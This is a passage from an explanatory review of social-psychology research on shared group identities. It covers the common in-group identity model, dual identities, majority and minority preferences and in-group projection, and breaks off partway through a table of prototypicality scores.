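Levine, Prosser and colleagues (2005), in *Identity and Emergency Intervention*, tested whether people would help someone who seemed to be hurt. They recruited male students at Lancaster University who supported Manchester United, without telling them that only United fans would take part. In the first of two experiments, each student filled in questionnaires about supporting the team, then walked to another building to watch a video. On the way he saw a jogger slip on a grass bank, clutch his ankle and shout in pain. The jogger, who was working for the researchers, wore a Manchester United shirt, a plain sports shirt, or the shirt of Liverpool, United's most bitter rival. Three hidden observers recorded whether the student stopped to help.

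The second experiment used the same accident with different students, again all United fans. This time the researchers said they were studying football fans in general, and that research usually focused on hooliganism while theirs would look at what ordinary fans got out of the game. The questionnaires asked about being a football fan and what fans have in common. The figures below show how many of the students who noticed the accident helped.

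| The jogger's shirt | First experiment: United fans | Second experiment: football fans |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester United | 12 of 13 | 8 of 10 |
| Liverpool | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Plain | 4 of 12 | 2 of 9 |

Students who had been thinking about United usually helped only a fellow United fan. Those who had been thinking about football fans in general helped the Liverpool fan almost as often as the United fan. The man in the plain shirt got little help in either case, because nothing showed that he was a football fan.

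There is no good evidence that the wider identity made students less willing to help the man in the plain shirt. Four of 12 students helped him without it and 2 of 9 with it, a difference far too small to mean anything with so few students. In the first experiment, the Liverpool fan was about as likely to get help as the man in the plain shirt, despite the rivalry. This supports Brewer's view that bias consists mainly of extra favour for the in-group. Levine and colleagues caution that the result might have been different near the United ground on a match day.

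Within each experiment, the differences between shirts were statistically reliable: United against the other two in the first, and plain against the other two in the second. The claim that a wider identity extended help to Liverpool fans is less secure, because it rests on comparing 3 of 10 in one small experiment with 7 of 10 in the other. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a probability of about 0.18 that a difference at least that large would arise by chance. The researchers also did not assign students at random to one experiment or the other. Students in the second reported weaker ties to United when asked afterwards, so they may have been less partisan from the start. Levine and colleagues think it more likely that the talk of football fans in general, and the discovery that the accident was staged, had lowered those answers.

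Some other doubts are easier to answer. The observers knew which shirt each student would see, but they rarely disagreed about whether he had helped. In the first experiment they judged that ten students, five of them in the Liverpool condition, had not noticed the accident, and the researchers excluded them. Some may only have pretended not to notice, but the pattern is the same if all ten are counted as unhelpful, with 12 of 15 students helping in the United condition, 3 of 15 in the Liverpool condition and 4 of 15 in the plain shirt condition. None of the students said they suspected that the fall was staged.

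The group boundary may widen further when everyone present is in danger. For the University of Sussex's *Effects of social identity on responses to mass emergency evacuation (ESRC project)*, researchers interviewed people who had lived through real emergencies. In crowds that already had something in common, such as football fans, the feeling of unity spread from supporters of one team to everybody affected. People who felt a stronger common identity reported more mutual help, and some had made sacrifices for strangers. The accounts rely on memory, and people who were helped by strangers may have remembered more unity than they felt at the time. But they suggest that a shared threat can widen a group's boundary within minutes, as Levine and colleagues did with a questionnaire.

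### Programmes for young children

Teachers and campaigners were trying to widen children's sense of "us" before psychologists tested the idea. The Green Circle programme, for children in the first years of American primary school, teaches that all people belong to one human family, using a picture of a circle that grows to include family, school, community and finally everyone. *Developing a More Inclusive Social Identity* (Houlette, Gaertner and colleagues, 2004) compared first- and second-grade classes that took part in the programme with classes that had not yet taken part.

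The clearest change was in which child the children said they would most like to play with. After the programme, they became more willing than the comparison children to choose someone of another race or the other sex. This is encouraging for a short programme, and choosing a single favourite playmate demands more of a child than a vague statement of goodwill. However, the researchers did not observe whom the children actually played with, and after several lessons about including others, the children may have known which answer adults hoped for. The lessons also encouraged kindness and sharing directly, so the idea of one human family may not have caused the improvement.

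Stories may improve children's attitudes to another group when they have few chances to meet its members. In *Changing Children's Intergroup Attitudes Toward Refugees*, Cameron, Rutland and colleagues (2006) had 253 children aged five to eleven read about friendships between children like themselves and refugees. Some versions stressed that the characters belonged to the same school, some their individual qualities, and some both their shared school and their separate backgrounds. Reading the stories improved attitudes to refugees, and the last version improved them most. Stressing common membership alone was less effective even with young children, who have had little time to grow attached to a group.

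The effects may also depend on a child's group. In a field experiment with 113 White and 111 Black children, Guerra, Waldzus and colleagues (*Little "we's"*, 2021) found that shared identities improved the two groups' behaviour in different ways. A school that reports only an average for all its pupils could miss this difference.

### National identity

A nation is a superordinate group, and politicians often appeal to it when they want rival groups to get along. In research that Dovidio and colleagues describe, people in Canada and the United States viewed immigrants more favourably and supported immigration more after reading appeals that emphasized immigrants' and non-immigrants' common membership in one group. The effect was strongest among people who favour a hierarchy between groups, who might seem the hardest to persuade. Kunst et al. (2015), in *We are in this together*, concluded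 that a common identity is crucial for getting members of a majority to make real efforts to help immigrants integrate.

Matthew Levendusky (2018), in *Americans, Not Partisans*, tested whether the same approach could reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. Some participants read an article about the strengths of the United States and then wrote about why they were proud to be American. Others read about something unrelated. The first group rated the opposing party roughly five degrees warmer than the second did on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. That is a modest change, since most partisans start out rating the other side very coldly.

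Levendusky also looked for the effect outside an experiment, in survey data from 2008. People interviewed close to Independence Day (July 4th) felt somewhat less hostile to the other party than people interviewed at other times. If this is right, ordinary national celebrations have some of the same effect as the article. But *No Additional Evidence that Proximity to the July 4th Holiday Affects Affective Polarization* (Mark Brandt and Felicity Turner-Zwinkels, 2020) used other data and found no further support for the holiday effect. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other one.

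The failure casts more doubt on the holiday effect than on the experiment. Writing about their pride in being American makes people think about national identity for a few minutes, immediately before they answer the questions, whereas they may spend the holiday mainly with relatives who vote the same way. July 4th may also have brought Americans together in 2008 but not a decade later, when the parties disagreed more openly about what the country stands for. In either case, there is little reason to expect routine reminders of a shared nation to reduce party hostility much.

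Stronger evidence of an effect from everyday events comes from sport. *Building Nations through Shared Experiences* (Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante, 2020) studied more than 70 official matches that the national football teams of sub-Saharan African countries played between 2000 and 2015. Large opinion surveys happened to be under way in these countries around the time of the matches, so the researchers could compare people interviewed just before a match with those interviewed just after. This is close to a real experiment because the date of a person's interview has little to do with the result of the match.

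After their national football team won, people were less likely to put their ethnic identity ahead of their national one, and they had more trust in people of other ethnic groups. Defeats had no comparable effect. Countries that only just qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations also had significantly less violent conflict over the next six months than countries that only just failed to qualify. Such narrow margins depend partly on luck, so the two sets of countries should otherwise have been similar. But national identity may not explain the difference in violence, because qualifying also puts football on television for weeks and may cheer people up or keep them at home. The survey results make national identity a plausible explanation, because trust and identity changed together after a win, but they do not rule out the others.

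*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024) is the largest comparison of ways to reduce party hostility. Jan Voelkel and colleagues randomly assigned 32,059 American partisans to a control group or to one of 25 short treatments proposed by academics and campaigners. Several treatments stressed an identity that members of both parties share, such as being American or belonging to the "exhausted majority" of Americans who are tired of political conflict.

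Nearly all of the treatments reduced hostility to the other party. Those that stressed common identities were among the strongest, along with those that introduced likeable people from the other side. The best treatments lowered hostility by about ten points on a 100-point scale. Because the study compared many rival treatments using the same questions, it is much better evidence than a single experiment run by a theory's supporters. It also shows that stressing a common identity is only one effective way to reduce hostility, since meeting a sympathetic opponent on video worked at least as well.

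Treatments that reduced hostility between partisans did not necessarily increase support for democracy. The treatments that most reduced support for undemocratic practices worked in other ways, by correcting false beliefs about what the other party wants or by showing what happens when a democracy collapses. Partisans may come to like the other side more as fellow Americans and still support using unfair means to keep it out of power.

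A shared identity can even worsen relations between groups if people disagree about what it stands for. *When Common Identities Decrease Trust* (Klar, 2018) found that reminding Democratic and Republican women of their common identity as women could reduce their trust in each other. *The Psychological Effects and Influencing Factors Of Common Ingroup Identity* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews both beneficial and harmful effects, including evidence that a common identity can reduce trust and helping and increase hostility. It calls on researchers to repeat the contradictory experiments and find out why their results differ.

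### How long the effects last

Most of these studies measured people within minutes or days. The students in Levine's study met the injured jogger shortly after filling in a questionnaire, and the fans in Nier's study could see the interviewer's hat while they decided. These experiments show how a shared identity affects people while they have it in mind, but not whether that identity lasts.

Voelkel and colleagues questioned some participants again about two weeks later. Several treatments still reduced hostility, but by less than at first. Two weeks is fairly long for the effect of a few minutes at a screen, but an American partisan would have to repeat the experience often to stay friendlier through an election campaign. The longest effect among the national studies was the six months of lower conflict in Africa, which also had the least direct link to identity.

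Dovidio has used a 2009 study of university roommates by West, Pearson and colleagues to address whether a common identity can last. Students reported 11 times, once every two weeks, on their friendship with a roommate from another racial or ethnic group. Friendship held up better among those who saw more in common between the groups. It declined among those who saw less, so living together was not enough by itself to preserve it. The researchers did not control how much each student saw in common, so students who were readier to make friends across racial lines may simply have been more inclined to see commonality.

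Dovidio and colleagues suggest how a brief sense of shared identity might have lasting effects. Someone who sees a former outsider as "one of us" is readier to help and to share personal matters. The other person is likely to respond in kind, and the two come to know each other as individuals. Their friendship may then survive after the sense of shared identity has faded. If so, a common identity would be most useful where people keep meeting, as in a school or a workplace, and of little use where they read one article and never meet anyone from the other side.

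Everyday reminders of the old groups can keep a common identity from lasting. Zhu and colleagues note evidence that a common identity can be short-lived when it competes with categories as important as race and religion. A stepfamily shares a kitchen every day, and merged banks can take down the old signs, but citizens of a divided country may go back to separate neighbourhoods, churches and news programmes.

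### People outside the new boundary

Two kinds of people can remain outside a shared identity after it has been successfully created. The first is members of the old out-group who were not there. In experiments by the psychologist Stuart Cook, which Brewer and Gaertner describe, highly prejudiced White participants worked with a Black colleague for an extended period, as equals with a common goal. They came to think very well of that colleague, but their attitudes to Black people in general, measured up to three years later in some cases, did not reliably improve. Participants could treat the person they knew as an exception. The first experiment was the only one in which attitudes changed significantly more than in a comparison group. In that experiment, another member of the team led a conversation about how discrimination had affected the Black colleague personally.

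Cook tested contact rather than a common identity, but the difficulty applies to both. If "we" means the people in this office, a member of the other group who works elsewhere does not benefit. In Nier's stadium experiment, fans were more willing to help a Black interviewer who wore their own university's hat, but nobody tested whether they treated other Black people any better afterwards.

Third parties may also become the new out-group. *The Role of Outgroups in Constructing a Shared Identity* follows two Mexican subsidiaries of European multinationals from before their merger until they had finished integrating. The old status differences between the subsidiaries disappeared, and their staff came to share an identity. At the same time, the distinction between the merged company and outsiders became sharper, and the head offices and Latin American divisions became new out-groups.

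This is one case, and subsidiaries seldom like their head offices anyway. But the new out-groups may have helped unite the staff, as the common enemy did at Sherif's 1949 camp. Few of the other studies could have detected a new division of this kind. Levendusky measured how Americans felt about each other's parties but not about foreigners, and the African surveys recorded trust between ethnic groups within a country but not between neighbouring countries. Levine and colleagues did include an outsider, the jogger in the plain shirt, and most of the students walked past him, though nothing suggests that they disliked him.

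## Keeping the original identity alongside the shared one

A one-group identity can also increase bias among the people it includes, because it requires them to stop thinking of themselves as members of their old group. People who care about that group may respond by favouring it even more.

### Wanting to belong and to be distinct

Brewer's doubt that loyalty can extend indefinitely comes from the theory of optimal distinctiveness, which Brewer (1991) set out in *The Social Self*. According to this theory, people have two opposing needs, to be like others and to be different from them. Attending a university of 30,000 students gives someone a group to belong to but doesn't distinguish them from the other students on campus. Joining the university's fencing club gives them company and also sets them apart. Brewer therefore expected people to be most loyal to groups that provide both belonging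 and distinctness.

An initial laboratory experiment found, as Brewer had predicted, that how strongly people identified with a group depended on the combination of the group's size and depersonalization (treating people as interchangeable). *Optimal Distinctiveness Signals Membership Trust* (Leonardelli and Loyd, 2016) applies the theory to trust. The theory implies that members of a small enough minority will trust one another even as strangers, because they see their group as optimally distinctive.

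A merger makes everyone's group larger, so on this theory it should leave people less satisfied if their old group was already about the right size. But the theory doesn't specify the right size in advance, so a failed merger is easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

Social identity theory leads to a similar expectation. If people think well of themselves partly because their group compares well with others, they need the groups to be different enough to compare. Stone and Crisp (2007), in *Superordinate and Subgroup Identification as Predictors of Intergroup Evaluation*, call losing this difference a threat to distinctiveness, and expect it to matter most to people strongly attached to their group. They cite a 2001 experiment in which Jetten, Spears and Manstead used invented test results to make two groups look either similar or clearly different. When the groups looked different,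 people with strong and weak attachments to their group showed about the same bias. When the groups looked similar, those with strong attachments drew sharper stereotyped distinctions between the groups. Telling people that they are all one group may provoke the same reaction in strongly attached members.

### When a common group increases bias

Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg tested this possibility with two groups of university students, one studying humanities and the other mathematics and science. *Subgroup Relations* (Hornsey and Hogg, 2000) reports two experiments comparing the common in-group identity model with a rival, the mutual intergroup differentiation model, which holds that groups get on best when they cooperate as distinct partners. In the first experiment, 178 students worked on a decision-making task without meeting anyone from the other group. The researchers varied whether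 students had in mind their university identity, their field of study, both or neither.

Bias was lowest among students who had both identities in mind and highest among those who had only the university in mind. A second experiment with 135 students produced the same pattern.

Thinking only about the shared group worked worst here, though on the simplest reading of the model it should have worked best. One possible reason is that the students had a shared label but no shared experience. Hornsey and Hogg's students worked alone and knew the other group only as a category, whereas the two trios in the 1989 winter survival experiment had worked together and won. A label by itself may threaten people's distinctness without giving them any new reason to like one another. Students also spend years in their field and may plan a career in it, so they have more reason to defend that identity than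 the trios had to defend a name.

In their second experiment, Hornsey and Hogg also found that people were more sensitive to how the researchers presented the larger group if their subgroup existed entirely inside it. For example, a college drama society would have no separate identity left if it dissolved into the college, but Catholic students there would still belong to a worldwide church.

*Recategorization and subgroup identification* (Crisp, Stone and Hall, 2006) reports four experiments on how people react to being placed in a common group. In the first three, recategorization increased bias only among people who identified strongly with their subgroup. The increase appeared on both questionnaires and implicit measures, which record reactions that people do not state openly. In the fourth, the researchers kept the subgroups in view within the shared group. Bias then did not rise among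 strong identifiers, and across all participants it was lower than in any other condition.

*Crossed categorization in common ingroup contexts* (2006) examines how participants evaluated people who shared one group membership with them but not another. Introducing a common group changed these evaluations when the original groups mattered little to participants, but when those groups were important to them, the original memberships continued to shape the evaluations.

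Attachment to the larger group matters too. In their first study, Stone and Crisp asked 85 British students how strongly they identified with being British and with being European. The students then read a paragraph suggesting that British people should give up "outdated notions of their special status" and see themselves simply as Europeans. Finally, they said how they would feel about working in a mainly British or a mainly French team, and how much they would want its leader to be British or French.

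Students who felt more British showed more bias against the French (β = 0.43), and students who felt more European showed less (β = -0.39), with the other identity held constant in each case. Students who felt more British rated the British team more highly but did not rate the French team lower, while students who felt more European rated the French team more highly and the British team about the same. These results fit Brewer's view that bias is mostly extra favour for the in-group, and suggest that a strong European identity extended some of that favour to the French.

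Everyone in this study read the paragraph, so we can't tell whether it provoked the students who felt most British. In later studies, Stone and Crisp found that British identity was linked to bias whether or not they had prompted participants to think about Europe. European identity was linked to lower bias only when they had. People with a strong national identity may be more biased in general. Better evidence that a common group can increase bias comes from Hornsey and Hogg and from Crisp and colleagues, who compared people with and without the common group in mind.

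These experiments show a clear advantage of a dual identity, which lets people accept the larger group without giving up the one they already value. Huo and Molina (2006) add that people need subgroup respect, the feeling that the larger group values their subgroup. They expected people who feel this respect to think better of the larger group and to be more tolerant of its other subgroups. Letting two old departments keep their names therefore does little to support a dual identity if the company ignores one of them in every decision.

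### Whether good feeling spreads to the whole out-group

Gaertner and Dovidio also expected a dual identity to help liking for a few out-group members spread to the rest of their group. In Cook's experiments, liking did not reliably spread this way. A one-group identity alone should make the spread harder, because people who no longer notice a colleague's original group have no reason to connect the colleague with it.

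Roberto González and Rupert Brown studied this question in experiments published in 2003 and 2006. Guerra and colleagues list both among the studies that produced inconsistent results for the two kinds of shared identity. Guerra's team cites the 2006 work as evidence that a dual identity is particularly effective for minorities, and as consistent with the idea that majorities respond mainly to a one-group identity. If so, whether good feeling spreads may depend on a person's group, and a dual identity will not always be the better choice.

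*How should intergroup contact be structured to reduce bias* (Guerra, Rebelo and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in Portugal that tested how far the effects spread. It brought together 180 children aged nine and ten, some of European and some of African descent. Both one-group and dual-identity sessions improved the children's attitudes to those they had met and to the other ethnic group as a whole, compared with sessions that stressed separate groups. The improvement in attitudes to the whole group lasted at least three weeks.

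This is encouraging because three weeks is much longer than most laboratory experiments cover. It also counts against the idea that good feeling spreads only when people keep the subgroups in mind. However, the children in the one-group sessions had probably not forgotten the ethnic groups, since they could still see one another's skin colour. A one-group identity may spread good feeling less well when nothing visible connects people to their old groups, as when two companies merge.

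### What majorities and minorities prefer

Humanities and science students have roughly equal standing at a university, but many groups in society have unequal standing. Dovidio, Gaertner and Kafati reported in 2000 that members of majorities prefer a one-group identity and members of minorities prefer a dual identity. These preferences resemble assimilation and multiculturalism, two common views about immigration and ethnic diversity. Supporters of assimilation want minorities to adopt the values of the wider society, often by giving up their own. Supporters of multiculturalism, or pluralism, want minorities to be full members of society while keeping their culture. Other researchers have found in a range of settings that majorities tend to favour assimilation and minorities tend to favour multiculturalism.

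Dovidio, Gaertner and Saguy (2009), in *Commonality and the complexity of "we"*, argue that majorities prefer a single shared identity because they want to preserve a system that gives them advantages, while minorities prefer a dual identity because they want to improve their position. If everyone is simply "American", members of the majority can keep their own customs and regard them as everybody's. Members of a minority may have to give theirs up, and may also find it harder to draw attention to unfair treatment. A dual identity lets them claim full membership while keeping their customs and still being able to point out unfair treatment.

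The reasons may also be less calculated. Many White Americans rarely have to think about their race, so "we are all Americans" may seem to them friendly and obviously true. A Black American who hears it may wonder whether the speaker is ignoring something important.

### Two experiments at Colgate University

If majorities prefer a single shared group, they may react badly when a minority member expresses a dual identity. Dovidio and colleagues describe two experiments that tested this with White students at Colgate University in New York State.

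In the first, each student watched a videotaped interview with a Black male student whom they expected to meet later. He was working for the researchers, who had written his answers to make a good impression. After some questions about his activities and goals, the interviewer asked how he saw himself. Depending on the version, he said he saw himself primarily as a Colgate student, a Black person, a Black Colgate student or a unique individual. The rest of the interview was the same.

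The White students then answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to Black people in general. As the session seemed to be ending, the experimenter gave each student an envelope from a campus volunteer organization. A letter inside asked for volunteers for four activities, including a Black student organization's work helping local children and teenagers. The experimenter said that nobody had to respond, and the students left their envelopes in a box on the way out. The researchers counted how many hours each student offered to the Black organization.

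The second experiment used the same kind of interview, without the "unique individual" answer. The Black student also said that pneumonia had put him behind on a project he needed to finish to graduate. The White students rated how much sympathy and concern they felt for him. Later they received a letter from him asking them to put up posters around campus, and the researchers counted how many posters they agreed to take.

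| How he said he saw himself | Prejudice (first experiment) | Hours offered (first experiment) | Concern for him (second experiment) | Posters taken (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Colgate student | 1.68 | 0.85 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| A Black person | 2.24 | 0.25 | 2.58 | 0.57 |
| A Black Colgate student | 2.47 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.46 |
| A unique individual | 2.32 | 0.55 | – | – |

Students offered the Black organization an average of 51 minutes after he called himself a Colgate student, and 18 minutes after he called himself a Black Colgate student. In the second experiment, they took nearly six times as many posters after the first answer as after the second. Mentioning both Colgate and his race got him essentially no more help than mentioning his race alone.

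Dovidio and colleagues also tested what might explain the link between his answer and the help he received. The White students' attitudes did not account for the difference in helping in either experiment. In the second experiment, their concern for him accounted for some of it. The link between his answer and the number of posters fell from 0.46 to 0.35 once the researchers controlled for concern, so about three quarters of the link remained unexplained.

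Neither experiment included an interview without the final question, so it is unclear whether "Colgate student" made the White students more generous or the mention of race made them less so. The "unique individual" answer, which mentioned neither the university nor his race, produced an intermediate amount of help. This suggests that both may have happened, although that answer did not reliably reduce prejudice compared with the two that mentioned race. Dovidio and colleagues do not give the number of students in either experiment, so it is hard to judge how precise the averages are.

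These results seem to contradict those of Hornsey and Hogg and of Crisp and colleagues, in whose experiments a dual identity produced the least bias. But those experiments changed how participants thought about their own memberships, while the White students at Colgate heard someone else describe his. People may like to keep their own subgroup identity and still dislike it when a member of another subgroup does the same. The word "primarily" may also have mattered, because some students may have understood "primarily as a Black Colgate student" to mean that he felt closer to other Black students than to the rest of the university.

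The researchers did not test how Black students would react to a White student who stressed being White. Dovidio and colleagues explain that a White person who says "I see myself primarily as a White person" is likely to sound extremely racist, so the two situations are not comparable. Without this test, they could not tell whether White students disliked hearing an identity that differed from the form they prefer, or disliked any identity that sounded as if it excluded them. Black students should dislike a purely one-group answer from a White student if the first explanation is right, but might not mind it if the second is.

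Dovidio and colleagues suggest two reasons for the White students' reaction, though the experiments tested neither. Members of a majority may assume that their own standards are those of the whole university or nation, a tendency called in-group projection, and so see someone who stresses another identity as deviating from those standards. They may also feel that a dual identity threatens their culture's dominance.

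### The reversed pattern in Portugal

In the Portuguese experiment of 2010, a dual identity reduced bias more than a one-group identity did among children of European descent, the majority. Among children of African descent, the one-group identity reduced it more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if majorities always preferred one group and minorities a dual identity, which makes it harder to predict how each will respond.

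*Translating recategorization strategies into an antibias educational intervention* (Guerra, Rebelo and colleagues, 2013) tested a longer programme, in which children aged nine to eleven met for 45 minutes a week over a month. A month after the last meeting, only the one-group version had reduced prejudice compared with a control group, and it again worked better for children of African descent.

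One explanation is that the two groups had a different history in Portugal than in the United States. Black Americans have lived in the United States for centuries and have a long-established identity there, while many Black families in Portugal had arrived from Africa within the past few decades. According to Dovidio and colleagues, Guerra's team suggested that the children of these immigrants wanted above all to be accepted as Portuguese and as equals. A dual identity would have reminded everyone that their families came from somewhere else. For White children, it was a way to accept their classmates as Portuguese while remaining a little different from them.

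In a later experiment, Guerra and colleagues (2021) found a different pattern among 224 children aged eight to ten from eight city schools. The children first worked on a version of the winter survival problem in groups of three, either all Black or all White. Each Black group then met a White group in one of three kinds of session. In one-group sessions, the children sat in alternate seats around one table, wore tags of the same colour and became "the Portuguese group". In dual-identity sessions, they sat at two facing tables, kept their old tags and added a shared one, with a name that mentioned both Portuguese and African origins. In two-group sessions, they kept only their separate names and tags.

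The researchers asked the children how much they had felt like one Portuguese group and how much like a Portuguese group of two origins. They also asked whether the children thought the other group saw them as, for example, nice or mean. Finally, the children said how much they wanted to play with members of the other group, invite them home, call them names or hit them.

White children who felt more like one group thought that Black children saw them more positively. Black children who felt more strongly that they had a dual identity expected a better opinion from White children. In both groups, children who expected a better opinion were more willing to play with children from the other group and invite them home. These results resemble the American pattern of preferences more than the earlier Portuguese one.

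Guerra and colleagues suggest that a change in citizenship law may explain the difference. Before 2006, children born in Portugal to immigrants were not citizens, but a new law then made it much easier for them to become citizens. Once more Black children were legally Portuguese, they may have felt secure enough to express an African identity as well, and White children may have found it more natural to include them in a single national group. The dates fit, since researchers had already reported the earlier pattern in 2005. But the experiments also used different methods. The 2010 experiment measured how children evaluated each other, while the later one measured emotions and intentions. The separate groups in the 2010 experiment also competed for a prize, and the researchers dropped this competition from the later experiment.

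The evidence for the new pattern is also weaker than for the old one. In 2010 and 2013, the researchers compared children in different kinds of session. In 2021, they relied mostly on how the children said they had felt, and the researchers could not assign those feelings at random. Children in the one-group sessions and children in the dual-identity sessions reported about the same sense of being one group and about the same sense of dual identity. A child's answer may therefore have reflected friendliness or confidence more than the session itself.

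The full chain of effects was also very small. For White children, being in either kind of shared-identity session was linked to feeling like one group (0.23), which was linked to expecting a better opinion from the other group (0.34), which was linked to friendlier intentions (0.31). The indirect effect, which is the product of these three numbers, was about 0.02 and not statistically significant. The effect for Black children was about the same size and equally uncertain.

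When the researchers asked about emotions, the difference between the groups was less clear. Among Black children, both kinds of shared identity were associated with more joy and ease around the other group. Together, the three experiments suggest that a group's preferred form of shared identity can differ between countries, and perhaps change within one. It is plausible that the citizenship law changed this preference in Portugal, but the evidence is weak.

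### What decides which form works

The contradictory American and Portuguese results led Gaertner, Guerra and their colleagues to develop what they call a functional approach, as Vala, Waldzus and Calheiros (2016) recount in *The Social Developmental Construction of Violence and Intergroup Conflict*. Under this approach, people favour whichever form of shared identity best serves their group's interests in their situation, so their preferences should change when that situation does.

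In *Group Status Drives Majority and Minority Integration Preferences*, Hehman, Gaertner and colleagues (2011) tested this at two universities in Delaware, one where 85 per cent of students were White and one where 76 per cent were Black. They asked 480 Black and White students about policies for the country and for their own campus. One statement in favour of assimilation was that it was pointless to emphasize racial identities when everyone was simply a student at the university. One in favour of pluralism was that the university should spend more on multicultural activities. The table gives average agreement with the campus policies on a scale from 1 to 7.

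| Students | Assimilation, mostly White campus | Assimilation, mostly Black campus | Pluralism, mostly White campus | Pluralism, mostly Black campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.20 | 5.89 | 4.42 | 5.38 |
| Black | 4.33 | 5.52 | 5.81 | 5.31 |

Black and White students both supported pluralism more where they were the minority, though the difference was only moderate among Black students. Black students also supported assimilation much more where they were the majority. These results are hard to explain if the preferences come from Black or White culture itself.

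Contrary to the prediction, White students on the mostly Black campus, where they were the minority, supported assimilation more than White students elsewhere. Only 29 White students from that campus took part, so the figure is uncertain. They may also have wanted race to matter less, since treating everyone simply as a student would protect them from being singled out.

The difference between the campuses is less likely to come from students with different views choosing different universities, because students' opinions varied less between the campuses on national policy than on campus policy. Hehman and colleagues also cite a study of Turkish and Kurdish immigrants in the Netherlands, where both groups are minorities. The two groups supported minority rights in the Netherlands equally, but the Turks supported minority rights in Turkey, where Turks are the majority, less than the Kurds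 did.

Minority groups don't all respond in the same way. Black children in Portugal responded differently from Black students at a mostly White American university. Hehman and colleagues suggest that the children in Portugal, who were immigrants, were less secure in their status. People who are unsure whether others accept them may first want to secure their membership, and only then want their differences recognized.

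People in the same position can react differently depending on how strongly they identify with their original group. A manager who merges two departments could expect staff who never cared much about their old department to accept a single shared identity. For staff who built their careers around it, the experiments by Crisp and colleagues suggest keeping the old department visible within the new one. The manager could also try to build attachment to the merged group. Stone and Crisp cite a study of shipyard employees in which those who identified more with their subgroup showed more bias, while those who identified more with the larger group showed less.

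A group's reaction also depends on whether the arrangement matches its own preference. Dovidio and colleagues cite research in which majority and minority members who disagreed about how much of their culture minorities should keep felt more threatened by each other. A school may please the majority and worry the minority by telling pupils to forget their backgrounds, or do the opposite by celebrating those backgrounds.

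People also care who proposes the shared identity. *Responses to Endorsement of Commonality by Ingroup and Outgroup Members* (Gómez, Dovidio and colleagues, 2013) found that Spaniards responded more positively to Eastern European immigrants after learning that other Spaniards saw both groups as Europeans, but less positively after learning that the immigrants saw both groups this way. At Colgate, by contrast, White students responded well when a Black student claimed the shared identity. His claim may have been easier to accept because nobody could dispute that he was a Colgate student, whereas some Spaniards may have doubted that the immigrants were entitled to say who counts as European.

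Danbold and Huo (2022) found in two studies that members of dominant groups tolerated social change and differences between groups as long as they expected the other group to assimilate. They felt threatened when they expected the differences to last, because they might then lose the ability to define the shared group's norms. A majority and a minority could therefore both welcome a dual identity while one side sees it as a step toward a single group and the other sees it as permanent.

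## When one subgroup sets the standard for the whole

In their in-group projection model of 1999, Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel proposed that members of a subgroup tend to see their own traits and standards as those of the whole superordinate group. Other subgroups can then look like poor members of the whole. A shared identity can therefore give people a reason to look down on each other that they did not have as separate groups.

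### How a shared identity can produce bias

*Superordinate identities and intergroup conflict* (Wenzel, Mummendey and Waldzus, 2007) sets out the reasoning, which comes from self-categorization theory. People can compare two groups only as parts of a larger group that includes both, just as they can compare apples and oranges as kinds of fruit. The standard for the comparison is the larger group's prototype, the ideal member who best represents it. Because people belong to the larger group too, they usually think well of its prototype, and so they think better of whichever subgroup comes closer to it.

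In the merged client-services office, billing staff might be known for being careful and support staff for being quick. Before the merger, a billing clerk could treat the speed of support staff as just the way support works. After the merger, everyone needs some idea of what a good client-services employee is like. A clerk who wants billing to compare well will tend to think such a person is careful. Support staff now seem to fall short of a standard that applies to them too, so the clerk rates them lower and may feel they deserve a smaller share of the bonus. Support staff, meanwhile, think a good employee is quick and feel billing is getting too much of it.

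On this view, unequal treatment causes conflict when the groups disagree about the standard. If both departments believed that careful work mattered most, support staff might accept their lower standing as fair, and the departments could remain unequal without conflict.

Mummendey and Wenzel expected projection to be strongest among people who are attached to both their subgroup and the superordinate group, since they care about the standard and also want their own group to meet it. They expected it to be weaker where people have no clear idea of the prototype or accept several prototypes.

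### Measuring how typical a group seems

The model's main measure is relative in-group prototypicality, which is how typical of the superordinate group people judge their own subgroup to be, minus how typical they judge the other subgroup to be. Researchers can ask for these judgments directly, but the question may reveal the study's purpose, so they often infer them from trait ratings.

In this invented example, staff from both departments use a scale from 1 to 5 to say how well two traits describe each group.

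| Group being rated | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Billing staff, according to everyone | 5 | 3 |
| Support staff, according to everyone | 3 | 5 |
| Client-services staff in general, according to billing | 5 | 4 |
| Client-services staff in general, according to support | 4 | 5 |

The departments agree about what each of them is like and disagree only about the office as a whole. One way to score their answers is to take each department's rating of how well its own distinctive trait fits the whole office and subtract its rating for the other department's trait. Billing staff give 5 to "careful" and 4 to "quick", so their relative in-group prototypicality is 1. Support staff do the reverse, so theirs is also 1.

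Another way is to calculate how far a subgroup's ratings are from those of the whole:

*d* = √[sum of (whole − subgroup)² ÷ number of traits]

Based on billing's answers, billing's distance from the whole is √[(0² + 1²) ÷ 2] = 0.71, and support's is √[(2² + 1²) ÷ 2] = 1.58. A smaller distance means a more typical group, so billing's relative in-group prototypicality is 1.58 − 0.71 = 0.87. Based on support's answers, support's score is also 0.87.

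Disagreement between the two groups, as found here, is stronger evidence of projection than a positive score from one group, because that group may actually be more typical. The choice of measure also matters. In two experiments, trait-based scores correlated with answers to a direct question at only 0.39 and 0.35, so the two methods may partly measure different things.

### Bikers, teachers and Germans

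Waldzus, Mummendey and colleagues (2004), in *Of Bikers, Teachers and Germans*, looked for this disagreement in three settings. In the first, 27 chopper riders and 27 sport-bike riders listed traits that set each kind of biker apart, then rated how well those traits fitted bikers in general. In the second, 60 German primary-school and high-school teachers rated both kinds of teacher, and teachers in general, on 18 traits. In the third, 153 science students from East and West Germany rated East Germans, West Germans and Germans in general on 20 traits.

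For bikers, a higher number in the first two columns means a more typical group. For teachers and Germans, a lower number means a more typical group, because the numbers are distances. In the last column, a positive score always favours the raters' own group. Scores can be compared only within a setting, because the scales differ.

| Who did the rating | Own group | Other group | Relative in-group prototypicality |
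|---|---|---|---|
| Chopper bikers | 3.58 | 3.24 | 0.34 |
| Sport bikers | 3.47 | 2.97 | 0.50 |
| Primary-school teachers | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.20 |
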